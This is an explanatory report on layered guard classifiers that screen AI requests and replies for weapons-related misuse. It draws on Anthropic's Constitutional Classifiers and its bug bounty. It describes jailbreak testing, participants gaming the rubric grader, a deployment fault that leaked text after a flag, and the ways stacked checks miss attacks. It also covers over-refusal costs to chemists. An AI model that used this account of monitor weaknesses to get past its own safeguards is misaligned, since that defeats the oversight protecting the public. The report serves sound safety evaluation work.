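# Layered and repeated guard checks on sensitive AI requests: what they stop, what gets through, and what they cost legitimate users

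## What guard checks are and how their errors combine

A guard check automatically examines a request to an AI model, the model's reply, or both, and is separate from the model's own training to refuse. AI companies run guard checks to keep their models from giving usable instructions in a few fields where misuse could do great harm, mainly biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattack. A company may run one check or several, often in a cascade, where a check that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends only what it flags to a stronger check that uses more.

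Every check lets through some dangerous exchanges (an exchange is a request together with its reply) and blocks some harmless ones from students, researchers, programmers and others with legitimate reasons to ask. Adding another check can reduce either kind of mistake, but usually increases the other. How much it helps depends on the rule for combining the checks' verdicts and on whether the checks tend to be wrong about the same exchanges.

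### Why developers add checks to a model that already refuses

Developers train their chat models to decline dangerous requests, but people can get round this training with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), turns to monitoring because current refusal training is not robust enough. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested one of Anthropic's models on jailbreak attempts that asked about chemical weapons. They kept only attempts that had worked on a model without refusal training, and they used jailbreak techniques that were not in the checks' training data. The model alone blocked 14% of these attempts. With one check on requests and another on replies, the system blocked 95%. Because every attempt had already worked on a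 model without refusal training, the 14% measures how well refusal training withstands jailbreaks, not how well it handles plainly worded dangerous questions.

One alternative to a separate check is to retrain the model on each successful attack. Sharma and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that what the model learned did not transfer reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. A company can also revise a separate check when a new danger appears, without retraining the main model.

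The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a strategy called defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after deployment, so that the failure of one does less damage. According to the update, three leading developers had recently strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. Company safety frameworks name refusal training and the monitoring of inputs and outputs only as general safeguards, according to the *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

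Sharma and colleagues describe their layers with the "swiss-cheese" model from the study of accidents. Each slice has holes, but the next slice can stop what gets through them, as long as the holes do not line up.

### Where a check can sit

The earliest check is on the request. It can stop an exchange before the model writes anything, but it can use only the request to judge whether there is a problem. That judgment is especially hard in computer security. Kramár and colleagues, who studied only checks on requests, point out that harmful prompts in this field closely resemble defenders' questions and somewhat resemble everyday programming requests, which are even more common.

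A check on the reply examines what the user would receive. Chat services display replies as the model writes them, so the check has to work on unfinished text. Sharma and colleagues built one that updates a score after every token (a word or a piece of a word), estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. When the score passes a set threshold, the system cuts the reply off. The user keeps whatever has already appeared. Holding back the whole reply until the check finished would prevent this, but every user would have to wait.

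An exchange classifier is a check that evaluates a request and its reply together, because some replies look innocent without the request that produced them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper, describes one that assesses the request first, then keeps reassessing the reply in the context of that request as the reply grows.

Models also act as agents that run programs, search the web and operate other software. The dangerous step may then be in a tool call rather than in what the model tells the user. *UniGuard* (2026), a comparison of guard models, includes guards for requests and replies and a specialised one for the record of an agent's steps. Risk in that record can come from tool use, from what the environment returns, or from many steps taken together. *TRACE* (2026) also separately scores guard models on the intermediate reasoning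 that some models write before answering.

Finally, a company can review stored conversations. This is too late to stop a reply, but the company can look at many exchanges from one account and restrict that account. There is less public evidence about this kind of check than about the others. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and do not cover the whole stack, including access controls and monitoring after deployment.

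Guard checks differ in type as well as in where they run. A check can be a general language model with written instructions, a smaller model trained for this one task, or an activation probe, which is a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal states and needs very little computation. Kramár and colleagues explain that monitoring all interactions with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service, whereas a probe adds only a small calculation because the guarded model already computes its internal states.

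### Operational detail, and how graders measure it

Developers try to withhold operational detail, meaning specific, correct information that helps someone carry out a dangerous task. They allow general knowledge of the subject, such as how a disease spreads or what a software vulnerability is, because a system that blocked every mention of a pathogen would be useless to medical students.

Sharma and colleagues base the distinction on what a non-expert would need from a model to do serious harm. The answers would have to be reliably correct, because a non-expert usually cannot check scientific claims. The model would also have to help with the vast majority of steps in a complex process, and its help would have to be detailed and specific. A universal jailbreak, meaning one prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a field, would meet all three conditions,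 so Anthropic tests mainly against universal jailbreaks.

Leakage is operational detail that reaches the user despite the safeguards. To measure it by rubric grading, researchers put a dangerous question to a model without safeguards and list the key points in its answers as a rubric. A language model then awards a point for each rubric item that the reply under test contains, and the researchers express the total as a percentage of the unguarded model's average score. For example, if unguarded replies average ten points and the reply under test gets four, leakage is 40%. Whether that counts as a successful attack depends on the chosen cut-off. Anthropic used half the unguarded score in its bug bounty and a quarter, with further conditions, in its automated tests, so the same reply could fall short in the bug bounty but count in the automated tests.

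The number can be too high or too low. Sharma and colleagues found that their grading had difficulty separating harmless knowledge from actionable information, and that long replies gained points through length alone, which makes leakage look worse than it is. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Security*, a review of automated security testing, that testing tools routinely record an attempt as a failure when the grader could not evaluate it. They argue that replies that break off midway or comply only in part come disproportionately from attacks that were working, so counting them as failures makes the target look safer than it is.

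A rubric that scores each reply separately will also miss information that the replies reveal only in combination. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines leakage by what a person can infer from a model's outputs, including outputs that look harmless individually.

### Recall, false positives, precision and refusals

Four rates describe how a check performs.

- Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the check catches. The remainder is the false-negative rate.
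- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the check wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are in fact harmful.
- The refusal rate is the share of all traffic that the system blocks, rightly or wrongly.

If a system blocks everything its check flags, its refusal rate is p·r + (1 − p)·f, where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of traffic that is harmful. Precision is p·r divided by the refusal rate. Recall and the false-positive rate depend on the check and the kind of traffic it receives, while precision also depends heavily on p. When one exchange in ten thousand is harmful, even a good check flags mostly harmless ones.

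On ordinary traffic, the refusal rate is close to the false-positive rate because nearly all requests are harmless. But the two are different quantities, and companies tend to publish the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, report a "flag rate", which they define as the proportion of queries refused. An average over all traffic can also hide which users are wrongly refused. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system refuses 0.05% of all requests, all by mistake and all from biologists, who send 1% of the traffic. The biologists then have 5% of their requests refused. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic at large.

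Most checks produce a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the check flags. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless users but misses more harmful exchanges, so recall figures for two checks are comparable only when the checks are equally strict. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set thresholds so that each classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and then compare how many attacks succeed. Moving a single check's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but a better check can reduce both. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* supports this for whole models, since refusing too little and refusing too much were not a one-for-one trade across the systems it tested.

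### Four ways to combine checks

An invented example shows how the combining rules work. A service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A lightweight check has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, while a strong check has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that within the harmful exchanges, and within the harmless ones, a mistake by one check doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

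If the service blocked on the strong check alone, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and block about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 110 wrongful blocks for every correct one.

If the service blocks an exchange only when both checks flag it, recall becomes r₁·r₂ and the false-positive rate becomes f₁·f₂, where r₁ and f₁ are the cheap check's rates and r₂ and f₂ are the strong check's. The service then catches about 86 harmful exchanges and blocks about 500 harmless ones, so precision rises from under 1% to about 15%. Four or five more harmful exchanges get through than with the strong check alone.

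A cascade applies this rule in an order that saves computing time. The light check runs first and flags about 50,000 exchanges, and the strong check examines only those, a twentieth of the traffic. The opposite order would give the same final verdicts but take more computing time. Because the strong check never sees what the light check lets pass, the cascade can't catch anything the light check misses. Designers therefore set the light check's threshold low. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this is practical because the first stage escalates an exchange (sends it to the next check) instead of refusing it, so its false alarms use computing time but only rarely lead to a refusal.

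Under the opposite rule, the service blocks an exchange if either check flags it. Recall is then 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), and the false-positive rate is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂). The service catches 99 or 100 of the harmful exchanges and blocks about 59,500 harmless ones.

| Rule (invented figures, independent errors) | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 | Harmless exchanges blocked | Precision | Refusal rate |
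|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| Strong check alone | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Block only if both flag | about 86 | about 500 | about 15% | 0.06% |
| Block if either flags | 99 or 100 | about 59,500 | 0.2% | 6.0% |

A confirming pass thus reduces false blocks but lowers recall, while an added blocking pass raises both. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with the blocking design, in which a predicted category of harm or a suspected jailbreak can override a verdict of "safe". Such overrides can only raise recall, but they may lower precision. Each added check soon helps less. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applied the "either" rule to classifiers that raise an alarm when a safety filter's traffic changes. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 cases, the best pair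 48, and all three together still 48. The combined false-alarm rate rises with each addition. To keep it fixed, the operator has to lower the false-alarm limit for each check as the number of checks grows (to 0.5% each for two checks under a 1% ceiling), which loses part of the gain in recall.

A weighted sum combines the checks' scores before either is turned into a yes or no. In Anthropic's 2026 system, when an activation probe has escalated an exchange, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the probe's score by 0.55 and a separate classifier's score by 0.45, then add the two. In an invented example, if the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the sum is 0.75. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the sum is −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the system would block the first exchange and release the second, although the checks disagree about both. The sum takes into account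 the size of each score, which is lost in a yes-or-no verdict. Its error rates depend on how the scores are distributed across harmful and harmless traffic, so no short formula gives them.

Kramár and colleagues use the score differently, with two thresholds on the low-compute check. An exchange that scores below the lower threshold passes, one that scores above the upper threshold counts as harmful, and only the uncertain ones in between go to a larger model. A harmless request that scores above the upper threshold is therefore classed as harmful without a second check.

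The fourth method asks one judge, typically a language model, several times and takes the majority verdict. If three passes are independent and each has a false-positive rate f, the majority wrongly flags a legitimate request when two or three passes err, which happens with probability 3f²(1 − f) + f³. For f = 5%, this is about 0.7%. By the same calculation, a recall of 0.90 rises to about 0.97. Voting therefore seems to improve both rates at once, which neither the "both" rule nor the "either" rule can do. But the improvement depends entirely on independence, and repeated passes by the same judge over the same text are unlikely to be independent.

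### When checks share their errors

The strong check in the cascade might repeat the first check's mistake on a fifth of the harmless exchanges that reach it, and judge the rest with its usual 1% false-positive rate. The service would then block about 10,400 of the roughly 50,000 harmless exchanges that the first check flagged, instead of 500, and precision would fall from about 15% to less than 1%. (The copied mistakes would also raise the strong check's false-positive rate over all traffic to about 2%. If that rate stayed at 1%, the strong check would flag only about 10,000 harmless exchanges in total, so the cascade could not wrongly block more than that.) The cascade would still save computing, but it would protect harmless users about as poorly as the strong check alone.

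Under the "either" rule, a harmful exchange gets through only when both checks miss it. If the cheap check's five misses are all among the strong check's ten, the pair catches 95 harmful exchanges rather than 99 or 100, so adding the strong check as a blocker catches no more than the cheap check does alone.

Noumi and colleagues describe the general case with likelihood ratios. A check's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false-positive rate, r/f. Multiplying the odds that an exchange is harmful before the check by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. When a confirming check errs independently, the two ratios multiply. In the invented example, the first check has a ratio of 19 and the strong check one of 90, which together make 1,710. The starting odds are about 1 to 10,000, so the odds after two flags are about 0.17 to 1, which is the 15% precision found above. If the strong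 check repeats a fifth of the first check's mistakes, its ratio on the exchanges that reach it falls from 90 to about 4.

Their example is an automated grader of simulated attacks, where 5% of attempts truly succeed. A crude grader with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3 has a precision of 0.14. Adding a second judge to confirm the grader's positives, with a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, raises precision to 0.57. The more the judge repeats the grader's errors, the closer its likelihood ratio gets to 1, where its agreement adds no information. They call two differently worded prompts to one model "one detector with extra latency". They advise making the second stage materially different by using a model from another provider, another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about a property that the first model cannot fake. The precision figures are calculated from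 assumed error rates, not measured, but the same arithmetic applies to any pair of yes-or-no tests, including guard checks.

Most measurements of how far models share errors come from tasks other than safety. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families judge how sentences relate to one another, and compared their verdicts with those of 100 human annotators per item. If k judges' errors have an average correlation φ, the judges are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. The correlation on the main dataset was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the value above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared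 with 99.99% for independent voters of the same ability. By the same formula, two guard checks that shared errors to this degree would be worth about 1.4 independent ones.

Other papers find the same pattern at different strengths. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges is equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident errors by a decision model, a cheaper and faster alternative to a language-model judge, and had language models judge the same items. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Leakage figures also come from rubric judges, so agreement among several graders supports those figures less than it appears to.

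Some evidence points the other way. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that different judges often give contrasting safety verdicts on the same input. This does not show that their errors are independent, because judges can disagree about where to draw the line and still make the same serious errors. Cunningham and colleagues provide more direct evidence from real attempts to extract dangerous information. An activation probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier protected better than combining the two classifiers. This fits the advice to look for a different kind of evidence, because a probe uses the guarded model's internal states and not just the text.

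Repeated passes of one judge tend to make the same errors, so they add little. If three passes of a judge with a 5% false-positive rate gave identical verdicts, the combined rate would still be 5%. Real passes vary a little. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) asked its judge a second time whether 200 pieces of reasoning contained false premises, and the judge gave the same verdict on 184. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of safety in conversations with images, ran its judge three times on identical outputs and got almost the same scores each time.

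Voting can remove little more than the variation between runs. If a judge flags a particular harmless request one time in five, a majority vote of three runs will flag it about one time in ten. But if the judge flags it four times in five, the vote will flag it about nine times in ten, which is worse for the user. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting also made results worse for small language models on most of the hard science problems studied.

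In practice, repeating a check and taking the majority vote improves accuracy a little. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority of three runs agreed with human ratings more often than a single run did on average. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives the most complete figures, for a guard that screens proposals in online organisations whose members vote on how to spend shared funds. On 144 labelled proposals, the guard's recall was 93.2% with one pass and 97.7% with three, and it did not rise further with five or seven. The whole gain came from two borderline malicious proposals that one pass missed and every larger vote caught.

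The voting rule can also be set to favor one outcome. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) accepted a proof only if all three runs of a judge approved it. This raised accuracy by about four percentage points for each of two judges that had approved proofs too readily, while a third judge, already balanced, did no better than its best single run. The equivalent for a guard check is to block an exchange only when every pass flags it, which spares harmless users the occasional stray flag but lets through any harmful exchange that even one pass misses.

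### What legitimate users pay

Refusal is the most visible harm to legitimate users, and the one companies count most often. *TRACE* states that a guard with a high false-positive rate blocks a large amount of safe content, which makes the service less usable.

Delay is harder to see in published figures, because refusal rates don't count harmless exchanges that the first check escalates and the stronger check then releases. In the invented example with independent errors, about 49,500 harmless exchanges take that route, roughly a hundred for each one that the cascade wrongly blocks. Users may not notice the delay if the stronger check runs while the reply is appearing, but if the system withholds the reply until the verdict, they wait for the whole pass. The guard in *Mind the Gap* took about 8.8 seconds per pass. Five passes run in parallel take about as long as one, while five in a row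 would take about 44 seconds.

In either case, one of those passes costs $0.016 and five cost $0.080. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so if a company includes this cost in its prices, harmless users pay almost all of it. Cascades and probes exist largely to reduce this cost.

Instead of refusing a flagged request, some systems send it to a fallback model, which is less capable than the one the user chose. The weaker answer may be good enough for a simple question, but for a hard problem in virology or software security it can lack most of what the user needed. Refusal counts don't include this loss.

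When stored conversations are reviewed, a false alarm can also lead to questions about a person's account or to its suspension, which blocks all their use of the service and not just one reply. People whose daily work resembles misuse, such as vaccine researchers, toxicologists and computer security testers, are the most exposed. GovAI recommends trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more capable in science, with compensating oversight wherever a company relaxes its restrictions for them. Researchers in these programmes get fewer false blocks but have to apply, prove their identity and accept closer supervision.

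## Anthropic's first input and output classifiers, 2025

In February 2025 Anthropic published a system of guard checks called Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma et al.). One classifier examines the request, and another examines the reply as the model writes it. Either can block an exchange alone (the "either" rule), and the system has no cascade.

Outside testers attacked Anthropic's prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. The researchers then improved the method and trained two new pairs of classifiers, one under the same broad weapons rules and one for chemical weapons only. These had tolerable refusal rates, but the human testing in the paper covers only the prototype.

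### Written rules and synthetic examples

The "constitution" in the name is a list of written rules. The chemical-weapons list forbids conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering Schedule 1 chemicals, a category in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and about evading the controls on these and on Schedule 2 chemicals. A second list covers what the classifiers should allow, including medicines, cleaning products, school laboratory work, and topics that share wording with the forbidden list but are unrelated to weapons, such as purifying natural gas. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because these classifiers are meant to detect only chemical-weapons content.

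To turn the rules into training data, the researchers had a language model without safeguards write requests in every category, forbidden and allowed, and then reply to them. Another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers made more examples by translating and paraphrasing the remaining ones and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added ordinary harmless text from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

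The allowed list helps catch attacks as well as spare users. Adding training data from it improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because of how the threshold is set. The researchers cap the false-positive rate, so a classifier that mislabels harmless chemistry as weapons work needs a higher threshold to stay under the cap, which lets more attacks through.

The request check is a language model fine-tuned to detect requests for forbidden material, or the material itself, in a conversation. It also blocks any request that would make the reply unintelligible on its own, because the reply check receives only the reply. It blocks such requests even when they are for a harmless puzzle, whatever the puzzle is about.

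### Scoring an unfinished reply

The reply check is a language model with an added output that estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. In training, every prefix (opening stretch) of a reply gets the same label as the complete reply, so a harmful answer that starts with two sentences of general background is labeled harmful from its first word.

For a reply of T tokens, let y be 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let pₖ be the score after k tokens. Training minimises

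λ · (next-token loss) + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ), with k running from 1 to T.

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log pₖ for a harmful reply and −log(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one. It is small when the score agrees with the label and grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong extreme. The sum has a term for every prefix, so the loss is lower the earlier the classifier recognises a harmful reply. When harmful and harmless replies share an opening, the score that minimises the loss is the proportion of those replies that are harmful. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, measures how well the classifier still predicts ordinary text. The researchers include it to keep the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely.

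This loss does not quite match how the check works in service, where one score above the threshold ends the reply even if later scores are lower. Sharma and colleagues therefore also train on the running maximum, the highest score so far. Take a harmless reply of four tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. With the current scores, the loss is about 1.2. With the running maximum, the 0.6 counts again at both later tokens and the loss is about 2.9, so training discourages brief false alarms that would cut off a legitimate user. However, the running maximum makes training unstable because only the highest-scoring token supplies a training signal. The researchers therefore start with the current scores and shift gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

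In their tests, a classifier that predicts its verdict as a word, as the request check does, was more accurate on replies than one that scores every token. They kept the token-by-token score because this made it simpler to show users the reply as it is generated.

The researchers ran the chemical-weapons classifiers on 10,000 complete replies to jailbreak attempts to measure how much a user has already seen when a reply stops midway. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts. When only the reply check caught an attempt, the researchers cut the reply at the token that first crossed the threshold and had a language model compare the fragment with an unguarded model's answer. The language model classified 117 fragments as harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. The share must be higher among attempts that only the reply check caught, since the request check stopped others before any text appeared.

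The 117 late stops are a sizeable addition to the roughly 330 attempts that the system did not block at all. The main automated results are based on complete replies, so they mostly leave out this form of leakage. The test also used a yes-or-no judgment of each fragment, so a fragment with one or two useful details could pass as harmless.

### The bug bounty

Anthropic ran a two-month bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, through the company HackerOne. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and were blocked at least three times. They had to find a single jailbreak that would make the guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer ten weapons-related questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

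The participants had advantages that most attackers lack. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and let them resubmit once.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort from usage logs. They divided the logs into time slots and counted the slots in which each participant was active, choosing the slot length that best matched the hours reported by 69 survey respondents. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's introduction corresponds to the lower end of that interval. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may have overstated their hours, which would inflate the whole range.

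Participants filed 113 reports, and 85 remained after the team removed those that were inapplicable or superseded. None answered all ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, and nine answered more than six at that level. At detail similar to an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Only four reports answered the hardest question at half detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

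The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so its false-positive rate must have been about as high. Even with perfect recall, its likelihood ratio would have been only about 2.3 (1 divided by 0.44), which makes a flag very little evidence that a user meant harm. The bounty therefore shows that outsiders had great difficulty finding a universal jailbreak against a system this strict, but not that they would have the same difficulty against one a company could sell.

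The count of zero also leaves out one report that appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. When the team investigated, it found an error in the deployment software that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the reply check had correctly flagged the text. That is roughly a hundred English words, enough for several specific details.

The released text was still leakage. A test that records only the classifier's verdicts would have counted these exchanges as successful blocks. Finding this kind of fault requires testing the complete service and checking the text that reaches the user's screen. The researchers treat this fault as a reason to have outsiders attack the infrastructure along with the classifiers.

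### How much a rubric score proves

All of these results depend on rubric grading, and "half the detail" is a looser standard than it sounds. The researchers built each rubric by combining the key points of five unguarded answers to a question, and a typical unguarded answer covers only about two-thirds of those points. If a rubric has 12 topics and the average unguarded answer covers eight, a bounty submission needs four to pass. The later automated tests would require only two, but unlike the bounty, they also require a language model to confirm that the reply materially answers the question.

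The researchers think that many of the bounty's successes came from participants targeting the grading, which they consider the weakest part of the system. When they read high-scoring replies by hand, they found some that touched on the right topics but lacked the context someone would need to act on them. If the researchers are right, the bounty's leakage figures are too high.

The bounty results may also understate the risk. A participant earned the full reward for a question once the reply had half the detail of a full answer, and had no financial reason to go further, so participants may have been able to find stronger attacks than the ones they submitted. The team that built the classifiers judged that high-scoring replies were not very useful. That judgment would be more convincing if independent chemists or biologists had made it without knowing which system produced each reply.

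Automatic graders can also refuse to grade a submission. Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers reports that in a later public challenge, this happened with about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Rerunning the grader with fixes would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. An error that small has little effect on an average, but a few wrongly graded submissions can change the result when the aim is to find out whether anyone answered every question. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed seven of the eight questions.

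### The multi-step model of uplift

Making a weapon takes many steps, so a person who gets good answers to some questions may still fail. Sharma and colleagues use a simple probability model to estimate how much their classifiers would reduce uplift, the increase in a non-expert's chance of completing a dangerous process. The process has N steps, and all must succeed. Each step has a 95% chance of success if the person has an answer as detailed as an unguarded AI model's, a 50% chance if the answer has half that detail, and a 5% chance otherwise.

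They assume, based on the best participant's six questions out of ten, that an attacker gets a detailed answer at each step 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten independent steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The chance of completing the process is higher because half-detailed answers also help. If a step succeeds 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one, its overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over ten steps this gives about 7%, compared with about 60% for someone with an unguarded model.

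The gap widens quickly with the number of steps. For 50 steps, the chance of success is about 8% without the classifiers and about 2 in a million with them, or roughly 36,000 times lower. The paper's median reduction is larger, at about 100,000 times, because a minority of lucky attackers get a larger number of detailed answers than usual and raise the average chance of success.

Nearly all of this reduction comes from assuming that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that an attacker has a 60% chance of finding a method that gives full detail on every step, and otherwise gets half the detail on every step. The chance of completing 50 steps is then about 4.6%, which means the classifiers reduce it by a factor of less than two. The actual reduction lies between these cases. A universal jailbreak works on most questions at once, so successes are likely to cluster, but the best participant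 still failed on four questions, which suggests that they do not cluster completely.

The model also assumes that a failed step can't be retried, although the researchers note that real non-experts could recover from some errors by asking again. If a person could retry each failed step once, with a fresh answer from the AI, the reduction over 50 steps would fall from about 36,000 times to about 13. The researchers can partly answer this objection, because the 60% is already the best result of the most successful of more than a hundred participants, over several reports and with feedback from a grader. A question that none of those attempts answered may not be answered on a retry either.

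Real steps also differ in difficulty. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the experts it consulted described processes that often have one or more bottleneck steps. Classifiers that reliably withhold help with a bottleneck can defeat the whole attempt even if they let through help with other steps, but blocking only the easier steps achieves little. The large differences between questions in the bounty make both outcomes plausible, and an average over ten questions cannot distinguish them.

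In the model, a detailed answer has a 95% chance of leading to success however the attacker obtained it. This simplification makes the classifiers look worse than they are, because evading them can make the answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues later found that two ways of evading the 2025 classifiers reduced the guarded AI model's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Rubric grading can miss errors that would ruin the procedure, because it checks whether a reply covers the expected points.

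Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and it is best used only for its general point that partial protection at each step can add up to strong protection over a long process, provided that one success does not make the next much more likely. The factor of 100,000 depends far more on the model's assumptions than on anything measured in the bounty.

### What each layer added

Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the bounty's prompts against four configurations to measure separately how much refusal training and each of the two checks contributed. At the half-detail cut-off, the attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and about 14% of the time against the same model with safety training. Adding the request check reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the reply check as well reduced it to 0.5%.

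The first figure is low because participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers, so even a fully cooperative model did not give the answer on the rubric. Dividing the other figures by it gives a better idea of the protection. If every attack that beat a guarded model would also have worked on the unguarded one, refusal training let through about 88% (14 out of 16) of the attacks that could work at all, and the full system let through about 3%.

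The 14% here is the share of attacks that *succeeded*, whereas in the earlier chemical-weapons test the model alone *blocked* 14%. That test used only attacks that could work, so its 86% success rate should be compared with the 88% here. Refusal training thus performed about equally in the two tests, even though the sets of attacks were rather different.

The request check stopped about six-sevenths of the attacks that got past refusal training, and the reply check stopped three-quarters of the rest. The comparison did not include the reply check alone, which might have stopped most of the same attacks. The figures therefore cannot establish whether the request check is more valuable or how much the two checks' errors overlap.

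The 0.5% is a rate per prompt. Someone who sends 600 prompts of similar quality could expect about three successes, though these may all be on the easiest question.

### The improved classifiers

The researchers next tried to remove most of the refusals while keeping the protection. They greatly expanded the list of allowed topics, used more training data, and reset the thresholds. They also built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used for the prototype's classifiers.

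Under the prototype's broad weapons rules, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, and fewer of the sampled bounty prompts succeeded against it than against the prototype. However, participants had designed those prompts to get past the prototype, and none had tried to defeat the improved version. An attack that fails against a new classifier might work after an hour of adjustment, so Sharma and colleagues warn that the results may not be fully representative.

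The better-known figures come from tests of the chemical-weapons version. The researchers generated attacks on ten questions by combining known jailbreak techniques, new ones from internal testing, and changes to the text. They held back 5,681 of these attacks for testing. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4% with the classifiers, according to Anthropic's announcement. No single technique got answers to all ten questions.

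In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the rise was not statistically significant, but this reflects the sample size and does not rule out a real increase in refusals. At the same rate, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more of them. The 0.38 points and the 1.74% come from classifiers with different rules, so they are not successive results for one system.

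The researchers estimated that the classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%, based on Anthropic's public prices and the average length of real exchanges, about 19,300 input tokens and 600 reply tokens. Because inputs are so much longer than replies, the request check processes about 97% of the text that the two classifiers handle, and the reply check accounts for less than one percentage point of the increase. The estimate assumes that the reply check runs once, on the complete reply, so checking replies as they stream could cost somewhat more.

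The researchers compared the trained classifiers with three alternatives that were cheaper to build. In each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as the check, following written instructions. One version had only the instructions, another reasoned in writing before its verdict, and another saw 32 examples. Although the trained classifiers were built from a smaller model, they blocked more attacks than any of the alternatives. They also added fewer refusals and cost less to run. More training data and larger classifiers improved protection.

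### What chemists paid

Sharma and colleagues tested how the classifiers treated chemistry by running the chemical-weapons version on real chemistry conversations from WildChat and on chemistry questions from two standard tests of language models, MMLU (exam questions) and GPQA (graduate-level questions written by specialists).

| Traffic | Wrongly blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations in general | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
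| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| WildChat chemistry conversations | 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that the model refused itself |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

People who asked about chemistry thus got about nine times as many extra refusals as users in general, and the classifiers nearly doubled their refusal rate. For the graduate-level questions in GPQA, the false-positive rate was almost 70 times the average rise in refusals. As in the uplift model, the chances of getting through multiply with each question, and this affects legitimate users too. If a chemist asked ten questions of GPQA's difficulty and the errors were independent, the chance of no false blocks would be about 5%. A working chemist's questions differ from test questions and probably include many routine ones, so the WildChat figure is a better guide to daily use and the GPQA figure to the worst case.

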